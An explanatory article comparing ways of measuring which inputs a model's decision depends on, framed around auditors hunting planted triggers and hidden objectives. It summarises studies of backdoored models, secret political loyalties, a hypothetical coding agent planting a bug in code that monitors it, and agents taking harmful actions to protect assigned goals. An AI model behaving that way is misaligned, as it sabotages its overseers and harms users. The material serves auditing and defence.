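# Which inputs does a model's decision depend on? Counterfactual, ablation, Shapley and attribution definitions compared

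## What it means for a decision to depend on an input

Feature attribution is the study of which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depends on, and how strongly. Banks use it to explain why a model turned down a loan, engineers use it to debug image classifiers, and AI safety researchers use it to find out why a language model took an action nobody asked for. Four definitions of dependence are in common use, and they can give opposite results for the same model. Under counterfactual sensitivity, a decision depends on an input if changing the input changes the decision. Ablation removes the input and measures how far the output moves. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the output into one share per input. Gradient-based attribution measures how steeply the output rises or falls when an input changes slightly.

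All four definitions treat a model as a function f that takes a list of input features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. A feature is whatever unit of the input is being studied, such as a column in a table or a pixel in a photograph. Saying that a decision depends on a feature is therefore a claim about f, not about what causes what in the world. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) distinguish a scientist, who explains data to learn about the world (for instance, which genes matter in a disease), from an engineer, who explains a model to check that it works as intended. Someone who audits a model for safety has the engineer's aim.

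### Features and decisions in a language model

With text, the feature may be a word, a passage of the prompt, or a concept that the prompt expresses. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked models to polish a company's funding email, and included among the documents a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. They then varied the country, the recipient of the email and the ethical content of the documents. A country's name is easy to swap, but ethical content runs through many sentences, so an edit that removes it may remove other things too. Aditya and Gerson's main caveat about their method is that it is hard to know what an edit to a prompt really changed.

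The output is harder to pin down. A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce a refusal on the first run and compliance on the next. The behaviour rate therefore stands in for "the decision". It is the share of sampled responses to one prompt in which a given behaviour occurs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability behind it the elicitation probability:

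p(x) = the probability that B(o) = 1, where o is a random response to prompt x

Here B(o) is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, but p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues found many prompts for which p(x) was above zero but below 1%. Such rates are easy to miss, because even a prompt with a rate of exactly 1% has about a 37% chance of producing no instance of the behaviour in 100 samples.

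CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a real case of dependence by degrees. The security firm gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase that was irrelevant to the task in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). Because the responses vary, the firm sent every prompt five times. Without trigger words, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable. With 250 responses for each version of the phrase, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points if the responses are independent, so the test can detect a shift of 8 points but not one of 2.

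Mentioning Tibet raises the rate at which the model writes flawed code by about 8 percentage points. This doesn't tell us whether the mention caused the flaw in any particular program, because the model also writes flawed programs when nobody mentions Tibet. CrowdStrike likewise says that the code is worse on average, but not every time the words appear.

### One case or many

CrowdStrike's percentages are averages over 50 tasks. With five responses per prompt, the measured rate for any single prompt can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, which is far too coarse to reveal an 8-point shift. The experiment is therefore well suited to studying the model's behavior in general, but poorly suited to studying its behavior on one prompt.

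Dependence is usually called local when it concerns one case and global when it concerns a population of cases. For example, we might ask which features led to one patient's diagnosis, or which features the model relies on across all patients. The answers ought to be related. Harel and colleagues point out that it would be confusing if age were crucial to a loan model overall but played no part in its prediction for any single person. They propose that a feature's global score should equal the average of its local scores, and prove that at least one published score, which credits a feature with its largest contribution to any group of other features, cannot meet this condition along with the rest of its own axioms.

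An average effect can hide a decision's dependence on an input. Suppose a customer's name raises the rate of flawed code by 30 percentage points in half of all prompts and lowers it by 30 points in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the name affects the rate in every prompt.

Rare behaviour gets lost in a similar way. Take two models and 10,000 prompts. In one model every prompt has a behaviour rate of 0.01%. In the other, a single prompt has a rate of 100% and the remaining 9,999 have a rate of zero. The average rate is 0.01% for both. Jones and colleagues use measures that tell them apart. One is the highest rate among the prompts, which is 0.01% for the first model and 100% for the second. Another is the chance of at least one bad response if each prompt runs once:

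1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

That comes to about 63% for the model with evenly spread risk and 100% for the model with the single bad prompt. A model with a planted trigger resembles the second model, and an auditor who looks only at average effects will see almost no effect.

### Three choices behind an explanation

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 methods for explaining models, many of them developed independently. They found that every method removes features and measures the effect, and that three choices define it completely: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. These choices can be combined freely, and each one changes what it means for a decision to depend on an input.

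Most models need a complete input, so a feature that is removed has to be replaced with something. The baseline is the value, or the distribution of values, that stands for the feature being absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the baseline as the answer to the question "Compared to what?" Common baselines include all zeros, the average of the data, random draws from the training data, a blurred copy of an image and a paraphrase of a sentence. In the DeepSeek experiment, one could delete "based in Tibet" or replace it with "based in the USA". If mentioning any place made the code worse by the same amount, deletion would show an effect and replacement would show none. Both results would be correct, because deletion measures the effect of having a location in the prompt, while replacement measures the effect of that location being Tibet rather than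 the USA.

The choice of replacement values matters even more when features carry overlapping information. Harel and colleagues mention data that record height in both centimetres and inches. If a model uses only the centimetres, replacing them with those of a random other person changes the prediction, as it should. But if the replacement must be consistent with the remaining features, the inches determine the centimetres exactly and the prediction does not change, so the one column the model uses looks irrelevant. If only the inches are kept, the same method makes the unused column appear to determine the whole prediction. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of removal can make a feature look important when the model makes no functional use of it. They still see a use for it, for example in detecting bias that comes from a sensitive attribute. For people who want to know how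 the model computes its answer, they suggest interventional methods, which set a feature's value regardless of the others.

The model behaviour is the quantity we measure as we add or remove features. It may be a single prediction, the error of that prediction, or the error over a whole dataset. A feature can raise or lower a prediction without making the model more accurate, so it can matter for the prediction but not for the average error.

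Language models add complications of their own. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, distinguish two ways of reading a decision. One can offer the model two labelled options and read the probabilities it assigns to the two labels, or one can sample free responses and have a second model classify them. Free responses allow a third outcome, in which the model neither takes the harmful action nor accepts the loss of its goal. The harmful-action rate is then a product:

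harmful-action rate = share of responses that reach either resolution × share of those that are harmful

A model that takes a harmful action in 5% of runs could reach the choice in 50% of runs and do harm in 10% of those, or reach it in 10% and do harm in half of those. Jaipersaud and Creager found that low harmful-action rates in their simulated agentic tasks, run on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, came mostly from runs that never reached a resolution. So a feature that makes a task easier to finish might raise the harmful-action rate without changing which option the model favours. In that case, the decision depends on the feature if "decision" means the overall harmful-action rate or the rate of reaching the choice, but not if it means the rate of harm among runs that reach the choice.

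With d features there are 2^d combinations of present and absent features, over a million for a prompt with 20 passages, so a method has to summarize the results. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present, and let D be the full set. One option is to remove each feature i from the full input and record the drop, v(D) − v(D without i). Another is to add each feature to an empty input and record the rise, v(i alone) − v(nothing). For a fire alarm that sounds if either of two smoke detectors goes off, with both going off, the drop is 0 for each detector and the rise is 1 for each, so both detectors are irrelevant by the first measure but fully responsible by the second. Other summaries average over many combinations, as Shapley values do, or report a small set of features that is enough to produce the output.

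Ablation and Shapley values fit this scheme directly. The 26 methods do not include counterfactual sensitivity, which changes a feature to a specified alternative, or gradients, which follow very small changes. Even so, someone has to choose the alternative value and the output to measure. Sarpong and Commey write that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

### What an auditor needs to know

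In AI safety, an auditor is a person or automated system that investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Researchers test auditing methods on models with planted problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "auditing game" in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective without revealing it, and other teams, who did not know the objective, tried to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such tests. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and does not disclose it when asked. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary responses, while others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only in particular contexts.

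One of the two main things auditors look for is a trigger, a condition on the input, often rare, that switches on a behaviour otherwise absent. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless example in which three Latin-sounding words, appended to an English prompt, make a model continue in French. A trigger need not be a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing such backdoors, distinguishes attacks that use a single trigger, attacks that require several triggers to appear together, and attacks in which the topic or sentence structure is the trigger.

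A hidden objective is a goal that systematically shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe a spectrum on which a backdoor gradually becomes a secret loyalty as the set of circumstances that activate it widens. They trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only if the user showed signs of holding extreme views that would benefit that politician. This condition is a concept that a user can express in countless ways, and meeting it raises the probability of certain outputs, so it is a feature on which the rate of a behaviour depends.

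An auditor may bring three different questions to such a model:

- What caused this action? Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent caught planting a bug in the very code that monitors it. The agent may be scheming, or it may be confused, and the remedy differs. This is a local question about one prompt and one action.
- Is there any input that would switch the behaviour on? Here the auditor may have nothing but clean responses. A single prompt with a high behaviour rate settles the matter, however unusual the prompt, and a low average over other prompts does not.
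- Can a factor be ruled out? A developer may want to show that a customer's identity played no part in the quality of the code. For that, the behaviour rate has to stay put when the customer changes, and it has to do so in every setting that the claim covers. A test on one prompt speaks only for that prompt.

### The example rule

A toy model is enough to show how much hangs on the definition. A coding model writes sound code unless the prompt mentions a certain year (a) and a certain customer (b), or contains a codeword (c). In either case it inserts a security flaw. The pair a and b is a trigger with two parts that must appear together, and c is a trigger that works by itself. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the rule is

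f(a, b, c) = 1 if (a and b) or c, and 0 otherwise

where an output of 1 means flawed code. These are all the inputs it can receive:

| Year cue a | Customer cue b | Codeword c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (sound) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (sound) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (sound) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (flawed) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (flawed) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (flawed) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (flawed) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (flawed) |

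The auditor has a prompt that contains the year, the customer and the codeword, and the model has inserted the flaw. The baseline prompt contains none of the three, and the model's code for it is sound. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, this model is deterministic, so its behaviour rate for any prompt is either 0 or 100%. The table gives its response to every possible input. Which of the three did the decision to insert the flaw depend on?

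## Counterfactual sensitivity: does changing the input change the decision?

The obvious way to find out is to change one of the three, leave the other two alone and run the model again. That is the counterfactual definition. To make it exact, write x[i → v] for the input x with feature i set to a specified alternative value v. For a deterministic model, the decision on x depends on feature i, relative to the alternative v, if

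f(x[i → v]) ≠ f(x)

With a language model we compare behaviour rates, so the answer has a size and a direction:

effect of the change = p(x[i → v]) − p(x)

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports effects as changes in how often a particular item appears in a model's answers. The experimenters inserted hints into the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and compared 100 answers with the hint to 100 without. Over 46 questions, strong hints lowered the item's rate in DeepSeek-R1's answers by a median of 88 percentage points, and milder hints by 60. These effects are too large to be chance, but when the rate is near 50%, two sets of 100 answers can differ by up to about 14 points by chance alone.

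The definition concerns a model's behaviour, so anyone who can send the model prompts can test whether a decision depends on an input, without the weights and without trusting the developer's account of how the model works. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) notes that even a huge neural network classifier can stay a black box, as long as one can observe its outputs for chosen inputs. The definition is also close to what people mean by "because". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) traces it to David Hume, who wrote of cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Courts apply the same idea as the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. The definition also gives answers that people can use. In an example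 from *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026), a rejected borrower learns that the bank would have approved a loan $16,000 smaller, and so knows what to apply for next time.

### The hint test

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the hint test, the basic version of this experiment for language models. The model answers a multiple-choice question, say with A. The experimenter picks another option at random, say B, puts a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before the question, and asks again. If the model now answers B, its answer depended on the hint.

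Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, all with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as an appeal to somebody's opinion, a visual pattern or a line of metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, or 29%. Young set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model nearly deterministic. With ordinary sampling, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the hint caused it unless the experimenter also repeats the question without the hint.

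*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of closed-source models on medical questions, distinguishes two rates. The flip rate is the share of hinted answers that differ from the model's answer without a hint. Hint adherence is the share of hinted runs in which the model picks the hinted option. If the hint points to B, a model that switches from A to C has flipped without adhering, while a model that would have picked B anyway has adhered without flipping. Only the flip rate measures counterfactual sensitivity. When the hint names the correct option, adherence may be high simply because the model already knew the answer.

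A hint's effect also depends on the type of question and the form of the hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), hints often failed to change the model's answers to algebra problems, but changed its answers to commonsense questions much more readily. An expert's suggestion changed answers more often than a metadata tag that marked the same option as correct.

The test appeals to auditors in large part because it doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. Zaman and Srivastava found that three small models did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched to the hinted answer. They argue that such an omission can simply mean the explanation is incomplete, because a short explanation leaves many things out. Whatever the reason for the omission, the switch shows that the hint had an effect.

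### When either of two inputs is enough

Zaman and Srivastava sensibly never hint at the answer the model has already given. If the model answers B without a hint, adding a hint for B changes nothing, and neither does removing it, even if the hint alone would have been enough to produce B. This problem, called redundancy, is the classic objection to the counterfactual definition. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing one changes nothing, as with the two smoke detectors, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

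The example rule has the same structure. If we remove the year or the customer from the auditor's prompt, the codeword still produces the flaw. If we remove the codeword, the year and the customer together still produce it. The decision is not sensitive to any of the three individually, so an auditor who tests them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though a prompt with none of them gets sound code.

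The test can therefore show that a decision depended on a feature, but if changing the feature alone doesn't flip the decision, the decision may still have depended on it. Halpern and Judea Pearl developed three versions of a theory of causation to deal with such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proves that a but-for cause, such as a feature whose change alone flips the decision, counts as a cause under all three.

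Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to look for dependence under a contingency, which means after something else has changed as well. Simplified a little, their definition of 2005 makes an event X an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is some contingency under which the outcome disappears if X changes and remains if X stays as it was.
- X contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "the match fell and somebody sneezed" would count as a cause of the fire.

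If the match had not fallen, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same argument, so is the match. In the example rule, the year and the customer each become decisive once the codeword is removed, and the codeword becomes decisive once either the year or the customer is removed. All three are therefore actual causes of the flaw.

Allowing contingencies can count too many things as causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw counts as a cause even though his rock hit nothing. Halpern and Pearl solve this by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle and restricting the contingencies to take Billy's miss into account. Someone who can only send prompts to a model can't add such variables. Suppose one version of the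 coding model checks for the codeword first and stops if it finds it, while another always checks all three features. Both give the same output for all eight possible inputs. It would be reasonable to say that the year and the customer play no part in the first version's decision when the codeword is present, but no experiment on inputs and outputs could establish this.

### Degrees of responsibility

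Actual causation is all or nothing. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, every voter is a cause of the victory, just as each of the winner's six voters is when the vote is 6–5. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a number that tells such cases apart. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the fewest other features that must change before this one becomes decisive. At 6–5 each of the six is decisive already, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0 five other voters have to switch before the vote stands at 6–5, which gives each voter a degree of 1/6. At 1001–0 the degree is 1/501. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In the example rule one other change is always needed and always enough, so the year, the customer and the codeword each have a degree of 1/2.

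These numbers add up to 1.5 in the example rule and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of the outcome. The codeword, which works alone, also gets the same number as the year, which needs the customer. Halpern admits that the definition is naive and suggests several alternatives, one of which takes account of how many different changes would make a feature decisive. In the example rule, this alternative distinguishes the codeword from the year. The codeword becomes decisive in three ways, by dropping the year, the customer or both. The year becomes decisive in only one way, by dropping the codeword and keeping the customer. Halpern cites psychological experiments in which people assign responsibility roughly by the 1/(1 + k) rule, and later experiments which suggest that people also consider how many changes would make a feature decisive.

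The degree also depends on how one divides the input into features. If the auditor's prompt contained the codeword twice, and either copy were enough, one would have to change three features to get sound code: both copies and either the year or the customer. Every feature's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model and the meaning of the prompt would be unchanged. Long prompts often contain repetition, so this affects comparisons of degrees across prompts in practice.

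When the auditor is unsure of the rule, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the possible rules, weighted by their probabilities, and call the result the degree of blame. Suppose the auditor considers the example rule and a simpler rule, in which only the codeword matters, equally likely. The codeword's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under the example rule and 1 under the simpler rule, so its degree of blame is 3/4. The year's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under the example rule and 0 under the simpler rule, so its degree of blame is 1/4.

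### Minimal edit sets and sufficient sets

In the 2015 version of the theory, Halpern tightened the rule on contingencies so that, when we test a cause, we may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. The lightning alone is then no longer a cause of the fire. The lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is part of it. For a model whose input features do not influence one another, a cause in this sense is a minimal edit set, which is a group of features whose joint change flips the decision when changing only some of them would not.

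A sufficient set answers the opposite question, namely which features guarantee the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define both in terms of logic. For an input x and a group of features S:

- S is sufficient if every input that agrees with x on all the features in S gets the same output as x.
- S is an edit set if some input that agrees with x on all the features outside S gets a different output.

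In both cases we keep only the sets from which we cannot drop anything. The literature calls the sufficient sets abductive explanations and the minimal edit sets contrastive explanations. For the auditor's prompt, the codeword alone guarantees the flaw, and so do the year and the customer together, so the sufficient sets are {c} and {a, b}. To get sound code, we have to remove the codeword and either the year or the customer, so the minimal edit sets are {a, c} and {b, c}.

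| Feature | Does changing it alone flip the decision? | Minimal edit sets that contain it | Sufficient sets that contain it | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year cue a | No | {a, c} | {a, b} | 1/2 |
| Customer cue b | No | {b, c} | {a, b} | 1/2 |
| Codeword c | No | {a, c} and {b, c} | {c} | 1/2 |

Each list determines the other. An edit flips the decision only if it disturbs every sufficient set, so a minimal edit set includes at least one feature from each of them. Likewise, each minimal sufficient set includes at least one feature from every minimal edit set. So, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, a feature belongs to some minimal edit set exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. A feature that belongs to neither is irrelevant to the decision. The table also gives the responsibility scores, since a feature's degree is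 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal edit set that contains it. But the sufficient sets show what an auditor would most like to know, which is that the codeword triggers the decision by itself and the year does so only with a second feature.

Relevance in this sense is defined for a particular input, not for the model as a whole. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that returns x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0 and x₃ is irrelevant. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1 and x₃ is relevant, because setting x₂ and x₃ to 1 guarantees that output whatever x₁ is.

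These sets are easy to find when there are only three features, but finding them is infeasible in general. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proves that even confirming that a given group of pixels is a minimal sufficient set for an image classifier is intractable in the worst case. The paper's tool, ReX, therefore approximates them. It divides the image into four rectangles, tests which combinations preserve the label when it masks the rest, subdivides the rectangles that matter, and averages the results over many random starting divisions. It then adds pixels in order of their score until the classifier returns the original label. The sets it finds average 3–5% of the image. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, ReX finds a small sufficient area around the rear tyre. There is also a second sufficient set that doesn't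 overlap with the first, so redundancy occurs in real classifiers too.

ReX's notion of sufficiency is weaker than Huang and Marques-Silva's. ReX requires the chosen pixels to produce the label when a fixed masking value covers the others, while Huang and Marques-Silva require them to produce it whatever values the others take. Chockler and colleagues consider the stronger condition and report that it gives much less intuitive results for images. For a prompt, the stronger condition can't be verified, because nobody can try every possible surrounding text. An auditor can show that a codeword triggers the flaw in a thousand different prompts, but this is evidence that the codeword is sufficient, not proof.

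### Changed to what?

The bank would have approved the borrower's loan at $16,000 less, but might still have rejected it at $1,000 less. So we can't say whether the decision depends on the amount without specifying an alternative amount. Halpern and Pearl's definition requires only that some alternative makes a difference, which is easy to satisfy for a feature with many possible values. It is correspondingly hard to show that such a feature has no influence. To show that a customer's identity doesn't influence the code, one would have to try every customer, or at least a representative sample.

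Removing a feature is only one way to change it, and the Tibet example showed that deleting a phrase and replacing it can give different results. A text edit may also change several things at once, a difficulty Aditya and Gerson raised about their own prompt edits. Even the one-sentence hint introduces an authority, an opinion and the letter B. If the answer switches to B, the professor's opinion may have influenced the model, or the model may have copied a letter that appeared just before the question. A single edit can show only that something in it mattered. Finding out what takes several different edits, such as attributing the same opinion to a stranger or having the professor mention B without endorsing it.

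### Masking words and editing concepts

Goethals and colleagues recently extended minimal edit sets to text generation. They treat a language model and a classifier that scores its output as a single system, run a prompt several times, and combine the scores into one number, such as an average. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a minimal set of words or sentences in the prompt that, when masked, moves this number across a chosen threshold.

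Their simplest example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", which they ran 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model. Most of the stories had a negative tone, but some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average tone rose above zero, though many stories were still negative. The word is therefore the explanation if the threshold for the average tone is zero. If they had asked what would make very negative stories rare, they would have found a different explanation or none.

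The search first replaces each word in turn with underscores, to mark the gap for the model. Any single word whose replacement brings the score below the threshold is an explanation. The search then tries groups of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips groups that contain an explanation already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

In one case study, Goethals and colleagues had two small open models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, write articles from news headlines, and used a classifier to label each article left, center or right. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, both models wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 of 10 for LLaMA. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0 of 10, and masking "to" reduced it to 1 of 10. Masking "to" probably had this effect because the gap in the sentence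 changed how OLMo continued it, not because the model's political slant depends on that word. This is the problem with edits that change several things at once.

Ten runs are also too few for a threshold of five to be reliable. If the true rate for a headline is 60%, masking a word that has no effect will still give fewer than five right-leaning articles about 17% of the time. With ten such words to test, the chance of at least one false explanation is about 84%.

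On average, the words' link to right-leaning articles does carry over to new headlines. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations, relative to their frequency in the prompts, and picked 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines, against 38.3% for 100 random ones. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister", the figure fell to 31.4%, which suggests that OLMo's slant depends on wording as well as subject matter. In another case study, they paraphrased sentences in prompts that had led to gloomy stories. The average negativity score fell from 0.39 to 0.28 when they chose the sentences by their method, and to 0.31 when they chose the same number at random. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing itself, not from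 the choice of sentences. The headline experiment has no comparable control, which is a reason for caution about its result.

The story prompts also contained redundancy. Their explanations averaged 2.2 sentences, so masking one sentence was often not enough to change the decision. In one prompt, a mock argument about the right to own dogs, one sentence described "any infringement on dog ownership" as immoral and another described any coercion against a person's dog as immoral. Masking the two together lowered the negativity score from nearly 1 to 0 in both models. Explanations in the headline study averaged barely more than one word, but the search tries single words first and stops at five explanations, so that average is weak evidence about how common redundancy is.

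*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang et al., 2025) edits concepts instead of words. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces one concept and adjusts the rest of the prompt to fit. If the prompt is "A man and his son playing frisbee in a park", replacing the man with a woman also changes "his son" to "her son". The result is a natural sentence without gaps, and an edit can add things the prompt never mentioned, such as the time of day. But a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposes and makes the edits, so the experimenter has to trust it to change only one concept.

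An automatic rater marks each output as a success or failure at some task, such as getting a model to answer a maths problem incorrectly. A language model then uses the results of many edits to write what Kalibhat and colleagues call a constitution, a list of the kinds of edit that tend to work and the kinds that don't. Unlike a prompt-counterfactual explanation, which concerns one prompt, a constitution is a claim about the model across prompts. The Google DeepMind team found that images from GPT-Image stopped matching their prompts when edits removed relations or the object of a verb, whereas Imagen 4 had more trouble when edits added unrelated objects or a conflicting setting. Adding an irrelevant variable to a maths problem often led GPT-5 to a wrong answer but had little effect on o4-mini or two Gemini 2.5 models.

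One can test such a list by using it to predict the effects of edits that were not used to write it. The predictions were right 91–92% of the time for images but only 67–78% for maths, on examples the team had balanced so that guessing would be right about half the time. The lists were more impressive for steering. With up to four edits in a row, random concept edits led GPT-5 to a wrong answer on 13% of the maths problems, while edits guided by the constitution did so on 62%. Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the success rate rose by 186% on average. Some of these successes may be due to the rater rather than the model, since the method assumes that the rater is reliable, as Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge.

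They also note that they optimise the constitution on single edits but apply edits in sequence. This brings back the redundancy problem. In the auditor's prompt, removing the codeword alone fails to produce sound code, and so does removing the year alone. A list compiled from single edits would therefore record both as ineffective, and nothing in that list would direct a search to combine them.

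## Ablation: does removing the input change the decision?

Every counterfactual test requires choosing an alternative input, such as another customer, a smaller loan or a different hint. Ablation removes the feature instead, so no alternative is needed. If a model stops writing flawed code once we delete a sentence from its prompt, the flawed code depended on that sentence, at least given the rest of the prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the example of removing "Hint: B" from a question and checking whether the answer changes, which is the hint test in reverse.

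Ablation can also be applied to a model's internal parts, for which it is often unclear what a meaningful alternative would be. Language models, for example, contain attention heads, small units that carry information from one word position to another. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues switched off each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance on school maths problems by about 41%, compared with about 6% for five random heads. Most of the loss therefore came from removing those particular heads rather than from removing five heads of any kind.

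### Removing one feature or keeping one

Let v(S) again be the output when only the features in S are present, and D the full set. The drop and the rise in the smoke-detector example have names:

leave-one-out score of i = v(D) − v(D without i)

keep-only-one score of i = v(i alone) − v(nothing)

Leave-one-out tests whether a feature is necessary in its context, and keep-only-one tests whether it has an effect by itself. Leave-one-out is far more common. Of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues catalogued, six remove single features and only one keeps a single feature. For the auditor's prompt, which contains the year, the customer and the codeword, the scores are:

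| Feature | Output without it | Leave-one-out | Output with nothing else | Keep-only-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year cue a | 1 (flawed) | 0 | 0 (sound) | 0 |
| Customer cue b | 1 (flawed) | 0 | 0 (sound) | 0 |
| Codeword c | 1 (flawed) | 0 | 1 (flawed) | 1 |

Leave-one-out ablation gives the same result as the counterfactual definition because of the same redundancy. Keep-only-one ablation identifies the codeword but not the year or the customer, because neither affects the decision on its own.

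Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, applied both tests to the sentences of a system prompt. They wrote one reply that follows the rules and one that breaks them, and measured how much more probable the model finds the safe reply:

margin = average log-probability per token of the safe reply − the same for the unsafe reply

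In their privacy example, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. Deleting the sentence that conveyed urgency raised the margin most, so that sentence was the largest source of risk. A sentence about conflicting instructions gave opposite results in the two tests. It was mildly protective in the full prompt, where it offset pressure from other sentences, but harmful when they added it to the bare task. Both results are valid, but someone deciding whether to delete the sentence from the full prompt needs the leave-one-out score.

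The margin takes little compute and can reveal a shift in a behaviour too rare to show up in a few samples. But it compares only two replies, and a model can word a rule-breaking reply in many other ways. Tang and colleagues hypothesise at the outset that a larger margin means safer behaviour in sampled responses, and they tested the method on a model with only a billion parameters.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

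Explanations of text usually highlight several words, so we need scores for groups. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such explanations, defines two. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, and r for the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that the model becomes less confident when we remove the highlighted words, which are meant to explain its prediction. The score is negative if the model becomes more confident instead. For sufficiency, a low score is good because it means that the model stays confident with only those words.

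Many methods rank all the words without choosing a group. For these, *ERASER* removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the drops. On film reviews, the popular method LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many random deletions, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187. A random ranking had 0.058, so deleting words at random would give about a third of LIME's score. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, ranking words by the model's attention weights gave a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 of a random ranking.

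Researchers still use both scores, but the scores don't always agree with other measures of the same thing. One such measure is the share of words one must remove to flip the decision. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that the explanations that do best on this measure may have the worst sufficiency.

The example rule shows how scores can come apart:

| Group | Output without the group | Comprehensiveness | Output with only the group | Sufficiency (0 is best) |
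|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {b} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {c} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b, c} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The codeword alone is perfectly sufficient, but its comprehensiveness is zero. The year and the codeword together score perfectly on both measures. An auditor who stopped at this result would not learn that the customer matters, or that the year has no effect without the customer.

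### The number of groups

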